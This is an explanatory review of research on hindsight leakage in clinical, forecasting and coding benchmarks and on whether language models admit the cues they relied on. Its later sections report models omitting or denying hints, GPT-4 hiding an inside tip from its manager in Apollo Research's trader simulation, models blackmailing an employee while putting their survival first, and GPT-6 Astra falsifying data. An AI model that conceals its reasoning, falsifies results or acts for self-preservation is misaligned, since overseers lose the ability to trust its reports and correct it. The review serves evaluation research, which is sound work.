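A hindsight cue is a trace of the outcome in the material a system reads, rather than in its memory. An explicit cue states the outcome, such as a diagnosis in a case description. An implicit cue only hints at it. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) gives an invented example of a 68-year-old woman. Her record from arrival at hospital lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of arthritis. A summary written after she went home mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee. The summary never names the diagnosis, bleeding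 in the gut, but makes it much easier to guess.

The cue in this example is the selection of facts. Wording can also be a cue, if the author writes "melena" (the medical term for such stools) where the patient said "dark". Other possible cues are a later treatment, such as a procedure to stop the bleeding, and a revealing omission, such as a detailed history that leaves out the heart.

Authors can leave such cues unintentionally. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an event had turned out saw that outcome as relatively inevitable, according to a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. Similarly, a doctor who writes up a case after the diagnosis may think the facts that fit the diagnosis are more worth recording.

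To check whether a model relies on an explicit cue, a tester can delete the cue and run the model again. Implicit cues are harder to test because the tester has to find them first.

### How diagnostic benchmarks use old records

In many diagnostic benchmarks, a language model reads a short description of a patient, orders tests, receives the results and gives a diagnosis. Because nobody can re-examine the patients, developers build the cases from old hospital records. They usually take the description from notes written after the diagnosis, most often the discharge summary. If the model orders a test that the patient never had, another language model, the simulator, makes up a result. The simulator often has the whole record, including the final diagnosis.

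Developers mostly guard against explicit cues by telling the simulator not to reveal the diagnosis and by removing it from the description. For example, in *VeriDx* (2026), a model checks whether the description directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers delete the phrase if it does. This check would not flag the black stools or the ibuprofen.

Zhu and colleagues developed HindAudit, an audit that separately measures the hindsight introduced by the diagnosis given to the simulator, the history given to the simulator, and the description given to the model under test. They used 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital's database, covering the 50 most common diagnosis categories.

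### Four descriptions of the same patient

To test the descriptions, the researchers wrote up each of 1,053 admissions in four ways:

- The patient's sex and main complaint.
- A reconstruction of what staff knew at arrival. It added the nurse's first assessment (vital signs, pain and urgency), allergies, past illnesses and family history.
- A benchmark-style summary, which a language model wrote from the records using the instructions of an existing benchmark, DiagGym. The researchers kept only summaries that passed DiagGym's check for a named diagnosis.
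- The history section of the discharge summary.

Four language models (Microsoft's Phi-4 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5) classified the descriptions, one at a time, into the 50 categories. The table gives the average percentage they classified correctly.

| Description | Original test | Diagnosis terms deleted | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
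| Reconstruction of arrival | 25.4 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| Discharge history | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.1 |

The models did much better with either text written in hindsight. Zhu and colleagues had found this while exploring the data, so they wrote down a rule for success and repeated the test on 1,091 other patients. The rule required both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, and they were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The patients came from the same hospital, so we don't know whether the gaps are as large elsewhere.

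A smooth narrative might be easier for a language model to use than a list of measurements. To check this, the researchers had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite the reconstruction as a narrative, which raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Changing the prompt mattered more, reducing one model's gap between the discharge history and the reconstruction from 20.7 points to 7.1.

DiagGym's check had rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. These words explain little of the advantage, because deleting them from all the texts lowered every score but left the gaps unchanged. The researchers also trained a simple text classifier on the summaries and deleted several classes of words, including those about treatment, tests and the hospital stay. With all of those classes deleted, the classifier was still right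 in 49.9% of cases, compared with 35.8% when it had only the main complaint. It gave the most weight to symptoms and abbreviations, such as "flatus" for a blocked intestine.

Six models also took an interactive version of the test, in which they could request up to eight examinations and received the patients' real results. Their scores averaged 7.2 points higher with summaries than with the reconstruction, and 12.5 points higher with discharge histories. Their ranking barely changed. A benchmark with this problem may therefore still help in choosing between models, at least when they differ as much as these did, but its scores overstate how well a model would do with the information available at arrival.

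### Why the gap is an upper bound

Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on hindsight because the reconstruction lacks something a doctor would have had. On arrival, patients explain what has happened to them, and doctors ask questions. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the reconstruction leaves out this conversation. The woman with the black stools might have mentioned them within a minute. The gap therefore has two parts:

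gap = effect of hindsight + effect of the missing conversation

If adding what patients said at arrival had raised accuracy from 25.4% to 35%, hindsight would account for only about 5 of the 14 points between the reconstruction and the summary. MIMIC-IV can't be used to measure how much each contributes. Gains were largest for illnesses that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure, such as a blocked intestine (48 points), and absent for headache. That fits the idea that knowing the result shaped the text, but patients with a blocked intestine also give a distinctive account of their illness, which could explain the gain.

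The bound also depends on the reconstructions containing no hindsight. They take past illnesses and family history from the discharge summary, and 32% of them include a diagnosis term, partly because patients had chronic conditions that were already known. If hindsight affected those sections too, the benchmark texts could contain more hindsight than the gap suggests.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers build cases from information recorded at arrival, or report a score based on such information alongside the main score. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly recommends freezing the information that was visible when someone queried the model. It treats reliance on doctors' orders that were already visible, as in the hospital models, as a separate problem.

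### The simulator had little effect

To test whether simulators leak the diagnosis, the researchers trained a program to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied it to simulated ones. If a simulator that is given the diagnosis leaks it, the program should predict the diagnosis more accurately from that simulator's results than from those of a simulator that isn't given it.

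Telling the simulator the diagnosis raised the program's accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and results from every simulator were less informative than the patients' real ones. One likely reason for the small effect is that the simulator also had the discharge history, which often revealed the diagnosis already. A text classifier could identify the diagnosis from this history in 55.9% of cases, while the program reading all the real examination results identified it in 40.0%.

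This does not rule out simulators hinting at the diagnosis. The test covered only laboratory results, and a simulator that writes a scan report has more room to give hints. There was also an exception among 175 patients with conditions that blood and urine tests usually establish, such as kidney failure. For these patients, one model listed the correct diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with simulated results than with real ones. The simulator may have made some results more typical of the illness than the real ones were. When a patient's real result was normal but the illness usually makes it abnormal, the simulator reported an abnormal result 61% of the time if it had the full record, and 39% if it had only the main complaint. The researchers chose this group after the main tests, so the finding needs to be replicated.

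### Placeholders create a new cue

Researchers often replace a diagnosis with a placeholder such as three underscores. In HindAudit, this made the diagnosis easier to predict. The text classifier predicted the diagnosis correctly for 49.1% of the unedited summaries, 49.5% after the researchers deleted the diagnosis terms, and 52.5% after they replaced the terms with placeholders. Placeholders probably help because they preserve how often, and where, the writer named the diagnosis. If notes on strokes usually name the diagnosis in the first line and notes on infections name it near the end, the placeholder's position helps distinguish the two.

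Whether the words were masked or deleted made almost no difference to the two language models for which Zhu and colleagues report both versions. The choice matters for audits that train a classifier on the masked text, as Cho and colleagues did with discharge notes, because the classifier could use the masks as a cue. Deleting the words avoids this, although an ungrammatical gap could presumably be a weaker cue.

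The researchers also describe a mistake in one of their planned tests, which compared the average probability that two classifiers gave to the correct diagnosis. One classifier read summaries and the other read only the main complaint. The averages were almost identical, so the test found no leak, but the classifier with the summaries was right 13.4 points more often. Its average probability was no higher because it was less confident. They recommend comparing accuracy, or a score that accounts for both confidence and correctness.

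### Choosing facts with the whole case in view

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) shows how much the selection of facts can contribute to a diagnosis, even when every fact is true and none names the diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 selected facts from 181 cases under two conditions. In the first, it requested one piece of information at a time without seeing the answer in advance. In the second, it was given the whole case except the diagnosis and picked the most useful facts in order. A fresh run of the model then made a diagnosis from only the chosen facts.

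After three requests, facts chosen without seeing the case led to a correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases, compared with 73.5% for three facts chosen with the whole case in view.

Part of the difference comes from wasted requests. A quarter of the requests asked for information the model already had, and others matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. Ling therefore cut the hindsight selection to the number of new facts the requests had produced in each case, and it still led to a correct diagnosis in 63.0% of cases. In a separate group of 120 cases, the model was right 31.7% of the time whether it asked freely or chose from a menu of available items.

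The experiment probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary cases, because Ling limited the main analysis to cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record. In those cases, a model choosing facts in hindsight could first work out the diagnosis and then pick facts that supported it. Someone writing a discharge summary is in a similar position, so the experiment is a fair imitation of how the answer gets into a case description.

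Ling uses the comparison to study how badly models gather evidence. For a tester, the comparison also means that a short, accurate list of facts compiled afterwards can make a hard case easy.

In *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of how a model's clinical judgement changes when it sees data from later in a patient's course. Ling groups their work with Fischhoff's as evidence that access to an outcome or to future information can alter later judgements. The model is openly given the later data, and the question is whether it can disregard them when judging an earlier moment.

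A system can reach a correct final diagnosis despite making poor decisions earlier in the case. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), five systems worked with complete patient records, and a judge scored their decisions against what was knowable at each point. The final diagnosis was acceptable in 77.8% of the runs, but 88.7% of the runs included at least one clinically unacceptable decision along the way. Each item of evidence had a random four-character code. A system that cited the code of an item from after the decision point must have seen that item, since it could hardly guess the code. This method misses systems that use later items without citing them.

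### Searching the web as of a past date

A forecasting system that searches the web can collect hindsight cues by itself. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks it whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile between November 2021 and the end of 2023. To imitate the situation in 2021, the researcher sets the search engine to return only pages from before the question opened. Most backtests with web search rely on such a filter or on pages' stated publication dates.

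In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they collected roughly 100 pages that were supposed to date from before the question opened. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also graded, the model's grades matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting the two lowest grades as one.

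About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Including pages with major clues raises these figures to 71% and 81%. A forecaster that reads only five pages per question would see fewer leaks, unless the leaking pages tend to rank near the top.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information got past the filters:

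- Someone updates an old page. For the question about North Korea, Google returned a list of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 and now included launches up to 2023.
- An old page displays new material around the main text. A 2016 article contained nothing from after the cutoff, but its list of related articles mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A comprehensive source leaves something out. A question from October 2021 asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The results included a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war.
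- A page gives the wrong date. One that reported its last update as 2020 also stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about whether NATO would gain a member.

Deleting the sidebar would remove the hindsight from the 2016 article but not from the CNN timeline, where no sentence gives the answer. Checking the printed date would not have caught the hindsight in the page about NATO.

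### The effect on forecasts

To measure how much such pages help, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The questions date from after the model's training cutoff, so remembered outcomes should not affect the comparison.

| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
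| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with major clues or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model did no better with clean pages than with no pages, and barely better than a forecaster who always predicts 50%. A handful of leaking pages more than halved its Brier score. Because the same model answered the same questions each time, this is good evidence that it relied on the leaked pages. It is weaker evidence of how much leaks inflate accuracy in a typical backtest, where a few leaking pages are mixed with many clean ones and some questions have no leak. Comparing a run with all the pages to a run with only the leaking ones removed would have measured that inflation.

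The score did not fall to zero even when every page revealed the answer. The researchers suggest that additional pages help the model confirm what it has read. They also told the model that the conditions for a "yes" had not yet been met and warned it about ambiguous dates, which may have helped keep the score above zero.

Older questions had more leaks. On Google, 46.3% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. This is another reason not to treat a drop in scores after the training cutoff as a measure of memory. If the model can search the web, leaking pages could raise its scores on older questions even if it remembers none of the outcomes.

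### Stricter filters

A stricter filter checks the content of each result as well as its date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines a date-restricted search with a second language model that checks every result before it reaches the forecaster. This second model is given the cutoff date but not the question or the answer. It removes any result that mentions something from after the cutoff, and any result it is unsure about.

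The checking model should not be given the answer, because it may remove legitimate evidence simply for pointing to that answer. The selection of remaining pages would then depend on the outcome and could itself hint at it.

The researchers had another model inspect 10,000 results that had passed the filter, and it found later facts in 137 of them (1.37%). People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had passed. If those 1,000 were a random sample, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1.7%.

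This rate is per result, so it cannot be compared directly with the 41% of questions for which Google returned a page revealing the answer. If a forecaster reads eight filtered results and leaks are spread evenly among them, about one forecast in ten will involve a leaking result. Many of those leaks may be unrelated to the question.

Four models answered the same 300 questions without search, with search filtered by date, and with search filtered by both date and content. GLM-5, for instance, scored 45 out of 100 without search, 72 with the date filter and 56 with both filters. Across the four models, adding the content filter lowered the score by 12.7 to 16.4 points. In the main benchmark, the best and worst of 27 model configurations were only 11.0 points apart, so two research groups using different filters could easily mistake the filters' effect for a difference between models.

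Not all of that drop is inflation, because the content filter also removed legitimate material, such as schedules of future events and speculation about them. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results and made plain errors, once rejecting a page from September 2025 as later than a cutoff in April 2026. But a filter cannot catch leaked outcomes when the recorded date of the outcome is wrong. The cutoff was the day before each question's official resolution, and for one question about Monaco, a report of the race already existed on that day.

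*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses two models from different companies to check when each piece of news became public, and discards it unless both agree. Experts audited 500 items and found that this reduced leaks from 8.6% to 1.6%. Five of the eight remaining leaks were only a day too late, which matters little for a forecast a week ahead. But the recorded date was correct for only 81% of the items, so the low leakage rate does not mean the dates are reliable in general.

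Another option is to save copies of web pages before the outcome is known and let the model search only those. Nobody can update the copies, so most of the problems El Lahib and colleagues found disappear. Hindsight can still affect how the search results are ranked. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, built a test on saved pages but ordered them using live Google results, and acknowledged that today's ranking reflects what people now consider relevant. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that researchers still have to check whether scores on saved pages agree with performance on live questions.

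### Repairs in a program's later history

Coding benchmarks can contain the same kind of leak. The AI agent gets a program as it was before someone fixed a bug, and has to fix the bug itself. Most of these programs come with a history of every change, kept by the tool Git. If the benchmark's developers copy the whole history, it includes the real fix, and the agent can look it up with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) points out that the agent doesn't need to have memorised the fix.

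*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that a benchmark of 300 tasks contained later changes, including the reference repairs. When eight models were retested with the later history removed, none scored higher than before. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks, and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0. Because the tasks stayed the same, the comparison tests reliance almost directly, although scores also vary between runs.

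Some of the history is legitimate to use. In a case described in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), the task description suggested that an old fault had returned. The agent searched the history for the original repair and copied it almost line by line, openly referring in its final message to "the fix pattern used before". The researchers call this a reasonable strategy that a human developer would also use. Their own benchmark removes the entire history, which prevents leaks but also removes earlier repairs that a developer could properly consult. Removing only the changes made after the starting point would keep those repairs.

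## Whether a model admits what it used

The coding agent that copied an old repair said so in its final message. Other models rely on a cue without mentioning it. Researchers have described this omission as anything from an incomplete explanation to deception, and the omission alone is not enough evidence to decide which description fits.

### Omission, false claims, denial and concealment

Suppose the model that read the letter about the tired patient no longer diagnoses an underactive thyroid when a tester removes the mention of levothyroxine. The model therefore relied on that mention, and it could fail to acknowledge this in several ways.

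| Behaviour | Example | Evidence needed, besides reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model cites only the tiredness and the weight | The drug is missing from the explanation |
| False claim to have ignored the cue | The model writes that it set the list of medicines aside | The statement itself |
| Denial | Asked whether the drug affected its diagnosis, the model answers no | A direct question and the answer |
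| Concealment | The model leaves out the drug so that the doctor won't learn it used the list | Evidence that the model left it out for this purpose |

The tester has to establish reliance first, because without it the omission and the answer "no" would both be accurate.

A false statement does not by itself show concealment, because the model may have no access to what determined its answer. Evidence that the model meant to conceal something could be a plan in its reasoning to avoid telling the doctor about the drug. It could also be a change in behaviour, if the model normally mentions the drug but leaves it out when told that someone is checking.

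### The hint experiment

Most of the evidence concerns omission and comes from one kind of experiment:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that it is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

If 30 of 100 answers change after a hint is added, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%. Researchers often call written reasoning a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

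According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They planted two kinds of hints, suggested answers and patterns in where the correct option appeared. These hints changed models' answers on a set of difficult tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that write long reasoning before answering. When hints changed the models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

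Young used the same types of hint on 12 models with publicly available parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, making 41,832 runs in total. The table covers the five hints that added text to the question. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
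| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do consistently better.

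Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because a small change in a question can alter a model's answer by chance. The sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If chance produced that many for every hint, it would account for 29% of the switches after the hint about an earlier conversation, but only 6% of those after the stolen answer key. The low acknowledgement rate for the earlier-conversation hint could therefore partly reflect switches that the hint did not cause.

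### What counts as acknowledgement

Young also classified the same reasoning a second way, using a program that counted any match for phrases such as "professor believes" as an acknowledgement. Three other language models judged the remaining cases. This method gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 82.6%, 12.9 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's classification gave.

The difference was much larger for the professor's opinion, at 97.3% compared with 53.9%. Reasoning that mentions the professor, then works through the problem and reaches the same answer, passes the phrase search even if it doesn't say that the opinion affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to check whether the answer depended on the hint, which is closer to acknowledgement in the sense used here.

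The ranking of the models also depended on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of 12 under the phrase search and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have been updated. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without knowing how the hint was worded and what counted as an acknowledgement.

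### Hints that appear only in the reasoning

Many applications show users a model's answer but not its reasoning. Young searched each separately for keywords related to each hint. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper by the same researcher, sorted 10,506 cases in which models had followed a hint:

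| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

These figures probably overstate how often models acknowledge hints in their reasoning. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "pattern", which can turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. The answers are shorter, so both chance matches and real acknowledgements are less likely there. The prompt also asked the models to select an option but did not ask what had influenced them.

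*Lie to Me* suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The companion paper offers the more innocent explanation that training which rewards only correct answers may teach models to leave out the hint. The keyword counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that models omit the hint, which matters to a user who sees only the answer. GPT-OSS-120B's answers never contained a keyword related to the hint.

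### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of Astra, a model released in September. The researchers added a patient's opinion to one set of health questions. Another model, acting as a monitor, judged whether the opinion had influenced Astra's answer.

The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, which made the influence hard to detect. The monitor did worse with Astra's reasoning than with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. A tester's judgment of which model was more open would therefore have depended on whether they read only the reasoning or only the answers.

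Leading developers do not publish comparable figures on how often their models acknowledge the information they used. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. None of the three reported a full set of tests for faithful reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic tested faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind's safety reports did not cover it systematically. Anthropic's system cards have consistently recorded some unfaithful reasoning, although less in its more powerful models.

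### Asking the model why

Young's experiment doesn't include a follow-up question, so it cannot show denial. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models to explain themselves. The researchers began with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that a model almost always included, such as Albert Einstein among the scientists.

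The researchers then inserted a reason to omit that item into the start of the model's reasoning. In the extreme version, the reason for leaving out Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

| Model | Left out the item (extreme / plausible reason) | Disclosed the reason (extreme / plausible) |
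|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% / 56.4% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% / 92.9% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% / 86.1% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a wider range of fields. The disclosure rates appear to include runs in which the model listed Einstein anyway and so had no omission to explain. Excluding those runs could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons from 35.3% to about 63%, but its rate for extreme reasons would still be about 7%.

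The experiment shows that models often give false explanations when asked why they did something. It is weaker evidence about whether they would deny using the planted reason, because the researchers never asked whether it had affected the list. They also counted an answer as disclosure only if the model repeated the reason and presented it as its own. A model that accurately said the text was not its own would have failed this test.

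Hao and colleagues also measured the models' internal activity during the false explanations, and found that patterns associated with deception and with sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were strongly active. This suggests that the explanations were not random errors. But a pattern associated with deception can also be active when a model writes something untrue without intending to mislead, so the finding does not show that the models were concealing anything.

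### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Researchers who run backtests often tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Li and colleagues tested whether this works, using nine models and 477 forecasting questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 resolved after every cutoff. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction worked and the two groups of questions were otherwise alike, the models should do equally well on both.

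The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. For example, if a model had Brier scores of 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, closing 48% of the gap would raise the first score to about 0.17. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. The researchers attribute this difference to heavier news coverage of political events.

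They also had the models write out their reasoning and used GPT-4o to check it for references to anything that happened after the date in the instruction. Three of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering.

| Models | Reasoning with no later references | Remaining gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 98.8% | 0.097 |
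| Six other models | 98.2% | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models produce cleaner reasoning while leaking more. The difference in cleanliness is only 0.6 points, and the comparison includes just three reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about such models in general. A more useful result is that almost all the reasoning in both groups looked clean, yet a gap remained.

Part of that gap could come from recency, since a model does better on events close to its cutoff even if it remembers no outcomes. Li and colleagues try to rule this out by comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they say had a cutoff in January 2025, did better, with 0.136. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23.

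This rules out the explanation that the questions were harder for everyone, but it does not rule out recency. DeepSeek-V3.2's training text ended later, so it had more recent news to draw on, even though Li and colleagues argue that both models faced the questions at the same distance from the outcome. The gaps that Zhang and Stadie found without any leakage were not far below the difference of 0.068 here. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent knowledge for the 2025 questions and did no better than GPT-5.1 on them, which supports leakage. The comparison therefore makes leakage likely but does not show how much of the gap it explains. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as both December 2024 and January 2025.

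Human forecasters did about equally well on both groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. This again helps check whether the groups differed in difficulty, but not whether recency mattered, because people could read the latest news before every forecast.

At least one question seems to be in the wrong group. Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, which Li and colleagues present as an event the model could not have learned about in training. But the ceasefire began in November 2024, and they list the model's cutoff as January 2025. The model also cited a report from 25 November 2024, despite the instruction to use nothing from after 2022. Misplaced questions like this would make the measured gap too small if the model had learned the outcome in training.

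Other examples show that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it used later knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash obviously breached the instruction when it gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia and Ukraine a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, and cited the rarity of ceasefires in past wars. A careful forecaster with no later knowledge could have written the same thing, so the text doesn't show whether the model remembered the outcome.

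*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that telling a model to pretend its knowledge ended at an earlier date works much better for facts a question asks about directly than for their consequences. In one example, a model had to pretend its knowledge ended in 2018 and say when the Tokyo Olympics took place. The expected answer was 2020, the original date, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. Across three models, the instruction worked for 82.5% of direct questions about facts but only 19.2% of questions about consequences, such as the Olympics question.

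Reasoning models did much better on the second type. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. The task differs from the one on which Li and colleagues found larger gaps, which may explain the apparent conflict. Here, a model can use its later knowledge to decide what to pretend, by working out that the delay happened after 2018 and choosing 2020 for that reason. This doesn't help with a forecast, where the model has to work out what probability it would have given without that knowledge.

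### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint makes reasoning incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A written explanation compresses a great deal of computation, so it cannot include everything that influenced the answer. In their main tests on three small models, when a model switched its answer, its reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time.

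Replacing this reasoning with three dots and asking for the answer again changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the tests, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases the reasoning contributed to the answer even though it left out the hint, which is a fair objection to calling such reasoning decorative. But the result doesn't show whether the model used off-limits information, because the hint may have shaped the reasoning.

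The researchers also ran each question 128 times and estimated how likely at least one of several runs was to mention the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% with 16 runs. That does not mean a typical explanation was complete. If a model mentions a hint in only one run out of eight, the chance that at least one of 16 runs will mention it is

1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

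More runs helped less for the other two models, and they barely helped with hints in data tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take this contrast as a sign that the professor's opinion was often just omitted for brevity, while silence about the other hints may reflect real unfaithfulness.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked at how an unmentioned hint affects a model's reasoning. They found 40 questions for which a hint raised DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B's chance of giving the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the opening sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times, repeating this with more and more of the sentences.

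The model reached the hinted answer more often as more sentences were included. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for the whole effect. The hint seemed to influence a series of small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

If this is typical, the model may not decide to follow the hint at any single point in its reasoning, and so may have nothing obvious to report. The study covers one fairly small model and hand-picked reasoning, so it shows that a hint can work this way but not how often it does. Chen and Young also found many cases where models mentioned the hint, so at least some influences are easy to put into words.

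A gradual bias can matter a lot. Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the name on a CV to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The name changed which considerations the model raised, such as whether the applicant was overqualified, and these considerations affected the decision. Models almost never mention this kind of bias in their reasoning. A rejected applicant would therefore see reasons that contributed to the decision, but would not learn that the name had affected which ones came up.

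Explanations can be useful even if they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their decisions helped observers predict the models' behaviour, and contained information that the observers could not have worked out from inputs and outputs alone. But some explanations were seriously misleading, so an auditor cannot trust a particular explanation just because explanations help on average.

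### The simulated trader

The clearest case of concealment comes from a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Its researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at a simulated company under pressure to improve its results. The model received an inside tip about a merger, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It often bought the shares anyway and gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its private reasoning included plans to hide the tip from the manager.

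Those plans are evidence of purpose, which the hint experiments lack. A rule also forbade the model from using the information. But the researchers designed the situation to give the model an incentive to use the information and a reason to hide that it had, so the results do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also much older than the models in use today.

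A stated plan is not conclusive either, because a model's reasoning can misrepresent its motives as well as its use of a hint. In another simulation, Macar and colleagues studied models that blackmailed an employee and wrote that their own survival came first. Removing those sentences and letting the model continue had little effect on whether it chose blackmail. The same test on the trader's reasoning would show whether its plans to hide the tip affected what it told the manager.

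Apollo Research later tested GPT-6 Astra for other kinds of deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them. The task involved no inside tip, so it did not replicate the trader experiment. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so Apollo Research did not treat the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour.

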